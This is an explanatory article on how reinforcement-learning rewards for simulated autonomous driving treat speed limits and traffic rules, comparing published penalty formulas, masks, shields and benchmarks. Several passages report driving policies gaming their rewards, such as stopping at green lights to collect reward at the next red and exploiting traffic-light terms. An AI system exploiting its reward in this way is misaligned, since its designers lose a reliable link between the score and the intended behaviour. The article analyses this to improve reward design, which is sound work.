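# Speed limits and traffic rules in reinforcement-learning rewards for autonomous driving: penalties, strict enforcement and permitted exceptions

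## How reinforcement learning teaches a car to drive, and where traffic rules enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers use it to train software that drives cars, mostly in simulators, where crashes hurt no one. They write the scoring formula, and traffic law has no influence on the result unless they build it into the training or the vehicle. The speed limit is about the simplest law to build in, because it is a single number printed on a sign. Yet *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) reported that none of the publications it examined strictly enforced the limit.

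### One car, one road, one limit

A simple example is a car on a straight, one-kilometre road with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Ten times a second, the driving software receives the car's speed, its position in the lane, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the current speed limit. Together, these make up the *state*. The software responds with an *action*, which in this example is to accelerate, hold speed or brake. The *policy* is the function that assigns a probability to each action in a given state. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts that network.

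After each action the *reward function* produces a number, the *reward*. Suppose it pays one point per metre. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.39 m in a tenth of a second and earns 1.39 points; at 60 km/h it earns 1.67. One complete drive is an *episode*, which ends when the car reaches the end of the road, crashes or runs out of time. The rewards of an episode add up to its *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

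Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is an average because traffic differs from one drive to the next. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that makes each later reward count for less than the one before. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a paper on training driving policies from recorded data, uses γ = 0.99 and time steps of 0.1 s. With these values, a reward ten seconds away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away about 0.2% as much.

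Discounting gives the car a reason to drive faster here. Without it, a car earns 1,000 points for the kilometre at any speed. With γ at 0.99, a car that holds 50 km/h earns about 139 points and one that holds 60 km/h about 166, because the faster car covers its metres sooner. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes that the undiscounted sum is generally considered the correct measure for a task with a natural end, but that nearly all driving papers discount anyway because it helps the learning algorithm. Only one of the ten papers it studied most closely had fully reported its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

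The one-point-per-metre reward does not depend on the speed limit. The state includes the figure 50, but a policy earns no extra reward for using it.

### Assembling the reward

A reward for distance alone is also a poor measure of other aspects of driving, so designers add more terms. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues sort these terms into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.

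The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise; the review cites a dozen publications for it. Other designers penalize a short time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would meet on their present courses. Progress terms reward distance or speed, or penalize missing a target speed. That target typically comes from the road's speed limit, so the reward can include the limit as a speed to reach as well as a maximum. Comfort terms penalize hard acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Nine of the reviewed publications left comfort out. Traffic-rule terms penalize breaches such as driving above the limit.

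The plain way to combine the four is to add them:

$$r = r_{\text{safety}} + r_{\text{progress}} + r_{\text{comfort}} + r_{\text{rules}}$$

The weighted sum gives each term a multiplier:

$$r = w_s\, r_{\text{safety}} + w_p\, r_{\text{progress}} + w_c\, r_{\text{comfort}} + w_r\, r_{\text{rules}}$$

Suppose our car is driving at 60 km/h and, in one step, gains 1.67 points for progress, loses 0.1 for a slight jolt and loses 0.5 for speeding. The learning algorithm receives only the sum, 1.07. A smooth, lawful step at 39 km/h would have earned about the same. Because the terms are added together, extra distance can make up for breaking the law.

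The review's criticism that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress holds only when the terms have the same scale. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), which trains policies in the driving simulator CARLA, uses no separate weights but builds the weighting into the terms themselves, subtracting 500 points for a collision and 20 for every step in the wrong lane.

The typical reward is still a weighted sum of terms, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025). *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) sums goal progress, distance from other road users, comfort and path-keeping, and its only main component based on a traffic rule is a large penalty for moving near the stop line of a red light. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a four-term sum as a balance of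 progress, safety and rule compliance. Rule compliance here means keeping near the lane centre and staying on the road. The speed term is proportional to v/80 km/h, so on our road it would be higher at 60 km/h than at 50.

Designers mostly set the weight of each reward term by trial and error. Researchers behind eight publications told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward, and all had trained a policy, looked at how it drove, adjusted the terms or weights and started again. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) try to be more systematic. They scale their terms to a common range and arrange them in levels, so that progress has a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort about 0.06.

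A reward that sums several terms can rank outcomes in ways its designers did not intend. Knox and colleagues used nine published rewards to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine.

Traffic-rule terms can go wrong in the same way. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, an earlier CARLA system whose reward function gives the car a reward at each step for being close to a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the reward with no risk of a collision. Some policies learned to stop at green lights and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually unlearned this, but the finished policy still slowed down when it approached a green light.

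A policy may not learn to follow a traffic rule if the reward has no term for it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars in the simulation. Some traffic rules can emerge this way without anyone coding them, but stopping at stop signs did not, which they attribute to a missing incentive. They also report that their policies exploited the reward at traffic lights.

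### Where else a rule can act

A penalty leaves the forbidden action available. Our car can still accelerate at 50 km/h, and doing so merely lowers its return. A rule that works in this way is a *soft rule*, and it need not take the form of a subtraction. Jaeger and colleagues pay the policy for the share of the route it completes in each step and multiply that payment by penalty factors:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

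Here RC is the share of the route completed, each p is 1 while the car follows a given rule and less than 1 while it breaks it, and T is a one-time penalty at the end of an episode for a collision or a red-light violation. A speeding car gets a smaller reward for the same metre of progress, but that reward is never negative.

Ending the episode is harsher, because a car stopped at 400 m loses the rewards it would have received over the remaining 600 m. *Dreaming Across Towns* ends an episode only after three continuous seconds in the wrong lane or one second off the road. The method also depends on the remaining rewards being positive on balance, because ending early raises the return if they are negative.

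Designers can also take the rule out of the reward and count breaches separately. The resulting problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*: maximise the expected return while keeping an expected cost below a budget,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

For our road, the cost c could be 1 in every step above 50 km/h and 0 otherwise. The budget d limits the average cost over many drives, so any value above zero allows some speeding.

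*Action masking* removes forbidden actions from the policy's choices. If the limit is 50 km/h, the software removes "accelerate" once the car reaches that speed, and no reward, however large, can make the policy choose it. A related method limits the motion of the simulated car. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) penalise speeding as one term in a weighted sum, and their simulator also clips the car's speed to the speed limit. If both use the same limit, the penalty has little effect. Unusually, the weights in that sum are drawn at random for each simulated driver and shown to the policy, so that one network can drive cautiously or aggressively.

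Finally, a separate checker called a *shield* can compare each action the policy chooses with the traffic rules and replace any that would break them, either during training or in the finished vehicle. Li and colleagues describe, among other examples, a filter that tests actions against predefined traffic rules before the car executes them, and a logic-based check that triggers a rule-based emergency response.

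Researchers disagree about which of these arrangements to call "hard". Jaeger and colleagues call a penalty hard if it ends the episode, and they treat the speed limit as a soft constraint that the car may break to avoid a collision. Li and colleagues reserve "hard safety constraint" for requirements that must hold at every step, which designers impose through filters, masks or replacement actions. The two usages conflict, because a collision in CaRL incurs a hard penalty even though nothing prevents the policy from choosing the action that causes it. Abouelazm and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, use "strict penalty" for leaving the road, which also ends the episode, and "soft constraint" for traffic rules, where a violation subtracts a fixed one point per step without ending the episode.

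It is safer to classify a method by whether the car can still break the rule than by what its author calls it. *Strict enforcement* is any method meant to rule out a breach at every time step, regardless of the reward the breach would bring. Masks and shields aim to do this, but penalties leave the breach possible.

### What the 2024 review found

Abouelazm and colleagues assigned each term in published reward functions to one of their four groups, leaving out terms that serve only the learning process, for instance by encouraging exploration. They then examined how designers had combined the terms. They cite thirteen publications that used plain summation, nine that used weights tuned by hand, five that switched between reward values according to conditions in the current state, and one that ranked its objectives in a strict order.

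Traffic rules made up a small part of the reviewed material. The review cites five publications that reward keeping to the lane, four that penalise exceeding the speed limit, one that penalises falling below the minimum headway (the gap to the vehicle in front), and another that rewards respecting the right of way and staying in the correct lane through a turn. The review concludes that the literature lacks a mechanism for complying with several traffic laws at once and for *rule relaxation*, the loosening of a rule in stated circumstances. It gives the example that "none of the publications strictly enforce speed limits" and says that designers instead penalise speeding according to how far the car exceeds the limit.

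The review does not define strict enforcement, and it examines reward functions. A mask or a shield would be outside the reward function, so the finding cannot show that no driving system had a firm speed cap. The claim about several laws at once also has a near-exception in the review's own material, because the publication that ranks its four goals in a strict order includes traffic-rule compliance among them.

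It still describes rewards accurately, though. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, reports that designers still add separate terms for safety, comfort, efficiency and rule compliance. The reward that Abouelazm and colleagues published a year after their review treats the speed limit as a soft constraint. Their results include successes, collisions, departures from the road, time-outs, progress and average speed, but do not count broken traffic rules, so a reader cannot tell how well the soft constraint worked.

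How large must a penalty be before driving at 50 km/h earns the most reward on our road, and does it matter whether the penalty grows with the excess? Does the law treat the limit as absolute? If a mask or a shield holds the car at 50, what happens when it needs to accelerate to avoid a collision? Many rules also apply at once on a real street, and the law suspends some of them in particular situations, such as when a car can only get past a stopped lorry by crossing a solid line. For these cases, Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks, which rank rules by priority, and reward machines, which change the reward as the driving situation changes.

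## How published reward functions treat speeding

The four papers that Abouelazm and colleagues cite for speeding penalties only partly support their 2024 finding. None of them strictly enforces the limit, but only three increase the penalty as the car goes further over it. The fourth applies the same penalty to any excess. Several driving systems published since then have no speeding term.

### The four cited formulas

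Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, trained a car to get through a busy roundabout in CARLA. At each step the car earns a reward equal to its speed, up to a limit of 5. Above that, the reward is 10 minus the speed:

$$r_v = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v \le 5 \\ 10 - v & \text{if } v > 5 \end{cases}$$

The paper gives no unit for speed. If speeds are in metres per second, the limit of 5 is 18 km/h. The car receives 5 points at the limit, 4 at a speed of 6 and 3 at a speed of 7, so this is a *graded penalty*, one that grows with the excess. The penalty is mild, because the reward stays positive until the car reaches 10, twice the limit, although Chen and colleagues describe it as penalising speeding. A car driving at 6 receives the same reward as a car driving at 4, which is within the limit.

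Anzalone, Barra and colleagues (2022), in *An End-to-End Curriculum Learning Approach for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, use a harsher formula, also in CARLA:

$$r = \begin{cases} -c_p & \text{if the car collides} \\ L - v & \text{if } v > L \\ \dfrac{v \, s}{(d/2)^2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here L is the speed limit and c_p is the collision penalty. The car follows a route marked by waypoints; s is a score for how well the car lines up with the next waypoint, and d is the distance to it. Suppose the car is on a 50 km/h road, perfectly lined up with a waypoint 2 m away, so that s and (d/2)² both equal 1. With speeds in km/h, the reward is 50 at 50 km/h, −1 at 51 and −10 at 60. The penalty grows with the excess speed, but the car also loses its entire progress reward as soon as it exceeds the limit.

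That sudden drop matters because no policy holds its speed perfectly. Suppose the car's speed swings between 1 km/h below and 1 km/h above its target. Under Anzalone's formula, a car aiming for 50 spends half its time at 49 and half at 51, and averages 24 points. A car aiming for 49 never exceeds the limit and averages 49 points. The formula therefore rewards keeping a small margin below the limit. The roundabout formula, rescaled to a limit of 50, does not, because the car averages 49 points whether it aims for 49, 50 or 51.

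Zhang (2022), in *Autonomous Car Driving Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in AirSim, a simulator from Microsoft, and made the penalty proportional to the relative excess:

$$r_{\text{speeding}} = \alpha_1 \min\left\{\frac{v_{\max} - v}{v_{\max}},\; 0\right\}$$

The penalty is zero up to the limit. With a weight α₁ of 1, the car loses 0.1 points at 10% above the limit and 0.5 points at 50% above. The paper also has a second speed term, but a misprint leaves out the "min" or "max" that should go with its braces. If the missing word is "max", the car also loses points for driving below the limit, which would fit Zhang's statement that faster driving should earn more. Zhang does not give the weights or the value of the limit. Speeding does not end an episode, but hitting an obstacle, straying too far from the centre of the road, running out of time or dropping below a speed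 of 2 does.

The exception is a 2021 follow-up with the same lead author as the roundabout paper. Its reward at each step is the car's speed in metres per second, minus 10 if the car exceeds 8 m/s (28.8 km/h). This is a *flat penalty*, which is the same for any excess. The reward is 8 at 8 m/s, −1.9 at 8.1 m/s and 2 at 12 m/s.

A flat penalty makes the limit harder to learn when the car is already well above it. As a car brakes from 12 m/s under this formula, its reward falls until the car reaches the limit, then jumps to 8. During training, the policy has to discover that jump by braking all the way to the limit. Under any of the three graded formulas, slowing a speeding car even a little immediately raises its reward.

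Graded penalties do not always work better in practice. For leaving the lane, Chen and colleagues tried penalties that grew with the distance from the route, or with the square of that distance, and found that a flat penalty of 1 point worked better. They report no such comparison for speed.

The four papers also differ in where the limit comes from. Anzalone and colleagues include the current speed limit in the policy's input, so the policy can respond when it changes. The two papers led by Chen each use one fixed speed in the reward. A policy trained that way may learn to stay near that speed, but it has not learned to obey signs. The roundabout policy is not given its own speed directly. Its input is a 64-by-64-pixel overhead image, at about 0.6 m per pixel, in which fading boxes show where the car has recently been. Chen and colleagues attribute most of their failures, in which the car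 ran into the vehicle ahead, to the lack of explicit speeds.

None of these studies' results show whether a graded penalty keeps a capable driving policy within the speed limit. Chen and colleagues report average returns and how often the car reached each point around the roundabout. Their best policy reached the end in 58% of 50 test drives. Zhang reports time to collision, headway and jerk. Anzalone and colleagues measure average speed, collisions and route-following, but not how often the car broke the limit. Their car averaged about 9 km/h, a speed at which the penalty would rarely have applied. They attribute the low speed to trouble coordinating the accelerator and brake and to poor recognition of obstacles.

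### Five kinds of speed term

Published rewards use five kinds of speed terms. The table shows the reward a car gets at 10% below the limit, 10% above it and 50% above it. The units differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Kind | Formula | 10% below | 10% above | 50% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, replacing the progress payment (Anzalone and colleagues, L = 50 km/h) | v up to L, then L − v | 45 | −5 | −25 |
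| Graded, penalty only (Zhang, weight 1) | min{(L − v)/L, 0} | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Flat (the 2021 follow-up, L = 8 m/s) | v, minus 10 if v > L | 7.2 | −1.2 | 2.0 |
| Symmetric around a target speed | 1 − \|v − L\|/L | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Capped | min{v, L}/L | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Absent (L = 50 km/h, not used in the formula) | v/80 km/h | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

A *symmetric* term rewards the car for being close to a target speed, whether the car is above or below it. If the target is the speed limit, driving at 55 km/h on our road earns the same as driving at 45. The roundabout formula is also symmetric, since it equals 5 × (1 − |v − 5|/5), which is 5 times the symmetric formula in the table. It is graded above the limit, as the review says, but it penalises lawful slow driving just as heavily. Zhang's reward would have the same shape if the misprinted term is a "max" and the two weights are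 equal.

The review cites five publications that set a fixed target speed and penalise deviations from it, and it classes these penalties under progress. Abouelazm and colleagues object that a fixed target ignores dense traffic and bad weather. If the target is 50 km/h, a car that sensibly slows to 35 in fog loses as much reward as one that speeds up to 65.

A *capped* term rewards speed only up to the limit. It does not penalise speeding, so a car that gains something else from arriving early may still speed. Rowe and colleagues instead cap the car's speed in their simulator. If only the reward is capped, the car can still drive at 75 km/h, but this term gives it no extra reward for doing so.

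The last kind of reward function has no term that depends on the speed limit. The table's example is the speed term from *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models*, without its weight.

This last kind may also have been common in the work that the 2024 review covers. The review cites eight publications that measure progress by speed, but only three appear on its list of papers that penalise speeding. One of the other five is set on a racing track, where a speed limit would make no sense, and the review does not say whether the rest discourage speeding in any way. Its sentence about penalties by degree therefore describes only four papers, not the whole literature.

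A reward without a speeding term can still discourage high speed indirectly. One formula in the review makes the collision penalty proportional to the speed squared plus 0.5, so the penalty for crashing at 60 km/h is about 44% larger than at 50 km/h. But the penalty applies only in a crash, so it doesn't affect the car's speed on an empty road.

### GIGAFLOW and other self-play systems

Some recent systems keep their rewards deliberately simple and rely on a very large amount of simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to control all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. The network trained on 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days, using one machine with eight graphics processors.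 It then outperformed earlier systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without having trained on any of them.

GIGAFLOW rewards each road user for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, and staying centred in and aligned with the lane. It penalises running red lights or stop signs and exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list no penalty for exceeding the speed limit. They draw the weights on these terms at random for each road user, which produces some cautious drivers, some that tend to run red lights and a few that will drive against the traffic.

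The policy's main safety result is that it drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents in simulation. Sisask and colleagues explain that incidents here mean collisions and departures from the road, so the result does not show whether the policy speeds. The distance and time imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, but a low average in crowded streets is weak evidence of how fast the policy drives when the road is clear.

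Sisask and colleagues followed GIGAFLOW's approach and published their formulas, which show in more detail how such a reward treats speed. None of its eight terms penalises speeding. One term gives a small bonus for every step in which the car moves along the road at 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) or more. The bonus does not increase above that speed, which is far below any ordinary limit.

The reward still favours faster driving, because the car also earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches. The waypoints are on average five seconds apart for a car driving at the speed limit. In a 20-second episode, such a car reaches about four and earns 1 point, while a car driving 50% faster reaches about six and earns 1.5. The bonus for moving adds at most 0.05 points. The slower car still gets some credit for the waypoints it has not reached, because the training method adds an estimate of the rewards that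 would have followed the end of the episode, but discounting makes those later rewards count for less.

Other parts of the system help keep the speed down. The car loses up to 0.01 points for each step in which it accelerates, brakes or corners harder than 3 m/s². Sisask and colleagues also limited the grip of the simulated tyres, after early policies took sharp curves at speeds impossible in reality. The collision penalty increases only slightly with speed, and is about 12% larger at 60 km/h than at 50 km/h. On a straight, empty road, none of these measures would stop a car from driving at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

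The policy also appears to receive no direct information about the speed limit. The inputs Sisask and colleagues list include the car's own speed, nearby road lines, other road users and the positions of the next two waypoints, but not the limit. At best, the policy could infer it from the distance between the waypoints.

Sisask and colleagues did not test whether a policy learns to keep to the speed limit as a by-product of avoiding crashes, but they did test other traffic rules. In 127 of the 128 scenarios in which a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it changed lanes before turning. The policy did much worse at yielding. In another 63 scenarios, two cars would collide unless one gave way, and a line on the side road meant that the car there had to yield. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the rule. When they hid the line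 from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scenario.

The cars had learned to avoid each other but not which should go first. They seem even less likely to learn a speed limit this way, because a policy that can avoid crashes at 60 km/h gains nothing by slowing to 50. This is an inference from the yielding test, and measuring speeds on roads with different limits would be better evidence.

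*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses an even simpler reward, which combines a weighted positive term for reaching the goal with weighted penalties for leaving the road and colliding. It has no term for the speed limit. This is less of a defect than it would be in a policy meant for a real car, because the agents are meant to create realistic traffic for simulations, and real drivers do speed. Sisask and colleagues, by contrast, want to put their policy on the road in Tartu, Estonia, and conclude that some traffic rules will need additional rewards or examples of human driving.

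### Does the 2024 finding still hold?

Eight systems from 2025 and 2026 give a rough picture of current practice. Three include the speed limit in the reward. Jaeger and colleagues reduce the progress reward while the car is speeding, Rowe and colleagues subtract a penalty, and the 2025 reward by Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues deducts a flat 1 point per step for breaking a traffic rule. The other five have no speeding penalty among the main parts of their rewards. They are GIGAFLOW, its reproduction by Sisask and colleagues, *Building reliable sim driving agents*, *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* and *Mining the Long Tail*.

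The finding that rewards do not strictly enforce speed limits therefore still holds in this sample. In the three systems that have a speeding term, the reward penalizes speeding but does not prevent it. Rowe and colleagues clip speed separately from their reward.

Most of these newer systems have no speeding penalty, and at least one of the three that do applies a fixed one, so the statement that designers penalise speeding by degree describes them poorly. This is a change from the review's four papers, but not necessarily from the wider literature of the time, because the review also cites publications that reward speed and lists no speeding penalty for them.

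Eight systems are too few to estimate what share of all current work leaves speeding out, and they are not independent. Sisask and colleagues set out to follow GIGAFLOW, and Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote both the GIGAFLOW paper and *Building reliable sim driving agents*, so three of the five systems without a speeding penalty come from one line of research. Some self-play research does address traffic law. *TerraZero* (2026) describes another self-play simulator and treats traffic-rule enforcement as a feature of the simulator, separate from the reward function.

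### What the benchmarks count

Researchers compare driving policies by their scores on shared benchmarks, which gives them a reason to train for whatever a benchmark counts. In CARLA, a policy drives set routes, and its driving score reflects how much of each route it completes and which infractions it commits. Sisask and colleagues report nine kinds of failure for these tests, none of which is speeding: collisions with pedestrians, collisions with vehicles, collisions with fixed objects, red-light violations, stop-sign violations, driving off the road, leaving the route, running out of time and getting stuck.

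This makes the scoring lopsided. A car that drives too slowly may run out of time, which counts against it, but a car that exceeds the limit loses nothing if it avoids the nine failures. Someone tuning a reward to improve these numbers would have no reason to add a speeding penalty unless slower driving happened to prevent enough crashes.

nuPlan tests policies on scenes from recorded real-world driving. Its score does include compliance with the speed limit, but it also contains incentives that pull the other way. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan strongly rewards forward progress, deducts points for hard braking and ignores red-light violations, so running a red light can improve a policy's score. In CARLA, the same act costs nearly as much as hitting another vehicle. A reward tuned to one of these benchmarks may therefore teach habits that the other penalises.

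The recorded scenes also give cars little opportunity to speed. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax last 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 m. That means an average speed of less than 45 km/h over 8 seconds, or less than 26 km/h over 14 seconds. GIGAFLOW's top score on nuPlan is therefore weak evidence that it would obey the speed limit on a long, clear road.

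A benchmark and a reward may define the same rule differently. Sisask and colleagues penalised a car if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red before the car has fully entered the intersection, even if the car has already crossed the line. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies and estimated that about 84% came from this difference. Speeding penalties could have the same problem, for example if the reward allowed a small margin above the limit and the benchmark did not.

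The Waymax results indirectly indicate how fast these policies drive. Each test starts from a scene recorded on a real road, and Sisask and colleagues report a "total driven ratio", on which the recorded human driver scores 100%. GIGAFLOW scores 107%, and their own two policies score 120% and 137%. If the ratio compares distances covered in the same time, all three policies drove faster on average than the human. They may still have been within the limit, because the human may have been driving slowly or waiting. The table does not include speed violations.

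## When a penalised policy still speeds

A speeding penalty works only if driving at a lawful speed yields the highest total reward. That depends on how much the rest of the reward increases with speed, which simple algebra can show for a single car on an empty road. The results describe the optimal policy, which a trained policy may fall short of, and heavy traffic may keep the car slow whatever the reward.

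### The best speed on an empty road

Suppose the reward pays a points per step for each unit of speed, and the drive lasts a fixed time. Above the limit L, a *linear* penalty deducts b points for each unit of excess:

$$r = av - b(v - L) \quad \text{for } v > L$$

Above the speed limit *L*, each extra unit of speed adds *a* points to the reward and subtracts *b*. If *b* is larger than *a*, the best speed is exactly *L*. If *b* is smaller, the best speed is the fastest the car can go. In the 2019 roundabout formula, the reward above the limit of 5 is 10 − *v*, which equals *v* − 2(*v* − 5). Here *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, so the best speed is the limit.

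A *quadratic* penalty, b(v − L)², starts gently and then grows steeply. Setting the derivative of av − b(v − L)² to zero gives the best speed:

$$v^* = L + \frac{a}{2b}$$

The optimal speed is always above the limit. Doubling the penalty weight b halves the excess, but no finite b removes it, because going slightly over the limit adds almost no penalty while the reward for progress still grows at the full rate.

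Suppose a car earns a points per unit of speed and loses a flat k points for exceeding the limit L. It earns av − k when speeding at v and aL when driving at the limit. Speeding earns more reward once v exceeds L + k/a, so the penalty only keeps a car at the limit if the car cannot go faster than that.

On our one-kilometre road, the car earns one point per metre, or about 0.028 points per step for each km/h. Suppose a designer scales all three penalties to 0.5 points per step at 60 km/h. The best speed is then 50 km/h under the linear penalty and 52.8 km/h under the quadratic one. Under the flat penalty, the best speed is 50 km/h only if the car cannot exceed 68 km/h. A car that can reach 130 km/h earns more than twice as much per step at that speed as at the limit.

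Quadratic penalties are still in use. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) squares the relative excess, ((v − L)/L)², and says the growing penalty ensures that the car keeps to the limit. The formula alone cannot ensure this. If the reward also included a progress term of v/L with equal weight, the best speed in a 50 km/h zone would be 75 km/h. Keeping the excess to 5% would require a penalty weight ten times the progress weight.

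The value of *a* must include every term that rewards speed. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* has two such terms, one for the distance covered in each step and one for the speed itself. Someone who added a linear speeding penalty to that reward and chose its weight by considering only the speed term would set the weight too low.

### A flat penalty at 18 metres per second

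The flat penalty in the previous section comes from *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020). The reward gives 1 point per m/s of speed and deducts 10 points above 8 m/s. A car at 18 m/s (65 km/h) therefore gets the same reward as one at the limit of 8 m/s (29 km/h), and a faster car gets more.

The other reward terms change the break-even speed only in bends. The full reward also deducts 200 points for a collision, 1 for leaving the lane, 5 times the square of the steering angle, 0.2 times the steering angle times the square of the speed, and a constant 0.1. On a straight road the steering terms are zero. At a steady steering angle of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), the break-even speed rises to about 22 m/s, and at 0.1 radians speeding never gives a higher reward than obeying the limit.

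The car also has to accelerate through the range between 8 and 18 m/s, where it earns less reward than at 8 m/s. At 3 m/s², that takes 3.3 seconds and loses about 167 points compared with staying at 8 m/s. The training town measures 400 by 400 m and has 100 other vehicles on about 6 km of road, or one for every 60 m, so a car there would seldom have room to recover the loss. The town's layout and traffic may therefore have done as much as the penalty to keep the policy slow, and the same reward on an open road could produce a very different policy.

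### A fixed route with a charge for time

Many drives end at a destination instead of after a fixed time. On a fixed route, a reward for distance adds up to the same total at any speed, so without discounting, even a tiny speeding penalty is enough to keep the car within the limit. The incentive to drive faster usually comes from a time penalty. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system whose reward Knox and colleagues describe, loses 1 point per second.

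Let the route be D metres long and the time charge c points per second, and let the car also pay a quadratic penalty for every second it spends above the limit. The drive takes D/v seconds, so the total cost is

$$\frac{D}{v}\left(c + b(v - L)^2\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero leaves bv² = bL² + c, which gives

$$v^* = \sqrt{L^2 + \frac{c}{b}}$$

The best speed does not depend on the length of the route. If speed is measured in metres per second, the best speed is 14.6 m/s (about 52.5 km/h) for a limit of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), c = 1 and b = 0.05. If speed is measured in km/h and b stays the same, the best speed is 50.2 km/h, so a published weight is hard to interpret without its units.

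With a linear penalty, a car driving above the limit loses D(b + (c − bL)/v) points in total. This loss rises with speed only if b is greater than c/L, which on our road is 0.072 points per second for each m/s of excess. If b is below that value, the car should go as fast as it can.

| Penalty above the limit | Fixed driving time, paid by distance | Fixed route, charged for time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, b(v − L) | Best speed is L if b > a | Best speed is L if b > c/L |
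| Quadratic, b(v − L)² | L + a/(2b) | √(L² + c/b) |
| Flat, k | L, if the car cannot exceed L + k/a | L, if the car cannot exceed L(1 + k/c) |

The right-hand column shows that the required weight depends on the speed limit. A linear penalty with a weight of 0.05 is enough on any road with a limit above 72 km/h but too small on any road with a lower limit. The quadratic penalty with the same weight allows about 1 km/h of speeding on a 120 km/h motorway and 4 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. A single weight for all roads therefore deters speeding least on low-limit streets, where pedestrians are most likely to be.

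### What discounting adds

The reason to hurry that discounting creates on a fixed route also affects how large a penalty must be. An extra metre now earns one point and costs the car the last metre of the route, whose point it would have received n steps later at a value of γⁿ. The net gain is 1 − γⁿ points, so a linear penalty has to satisfy

$$b > a(1 - \gamma^n)$$

With γ at 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, a car at the start of our road is 720 steps from the end, and the bracket is 0.999. The policy behaves almost as if the road never ended, so the thresholds for a fixed driving time apply. Seven seconds from the end, a penalty about half as large is enough to prevent speeding. Without discounting, any penalty is enough, whatever the value of n.

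When the reward penalises time, the effect is the opposite. For a car n steps from its destination, discounting multiplies the value of arriving a second earlier by γⁿ. In the example above, the car would exceed the limit by the full 2.5 km/h only as it arrives, by about half that seven seconds before arrival, and by almost nothing a minute before. Someone who tested such a policy only in the middle of long routes could conclude that it obeys the limit.

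A discount factor doesn't correspond to a fixed number of seconds either. Chen, Li and Tomizuka also use 0.99, but their car holds each action for four frames of 0.1 s. If the discount applies once per action, their policy's time horizon is four times as long as that of a policy that chooses a new action every frame.

### Ending the episode as a price

Ending the drive at the first breach seems to put speeding beyond any price. In fact it charges the reward the car would have earned afterwards. A car that earns 8 points per step and never stops driving has a discounted future worth

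$$\frac{8}{1 - 0.99} = 800$$

If speeding ended the episode, this car would lose about 800 points for one step above the limit, far more than the few it could gain in that step. On a long, clear road, this strongly deters speeding.

When speeding ends the episode, the car loses less if it has less future reward left to earn. With ten steps left, it loses about 76 points. A car stuck behind a broken-down lorry, with no further progress to earn, loses nothing. The risk of accidental breaches also reduces the loss. If the car's speed has a 1% chance of straying over the limit in each step, its expected future reward falls to about 400 points. The policy can raise that figure again by driving more slowly.

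Jaeger and colleagues end episodes for collisions and red-light violations, but not for speeding. The car earns a total of 100 points for completing a route and loses 1 point if either infraction ends the episode. Before discounting, it therefore loses up to 101 points by running a red light at the start of the route, but at most 11 by running one after 90% of the route. They keep the extra deduction small because almost every attempt to drive ends badly early in training, and a large deduction would teach the car not to start.

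*Beyond Policy Support* scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A collision replaces the score for the whole stretch with −5 and removes the estimate of later rewards. Rowe and colleagues stop an offending car and leave it in place as an obstacle for the others. All these penalties are finite, so a policy will still incur one when it expects to gain more than the penalty takes away.

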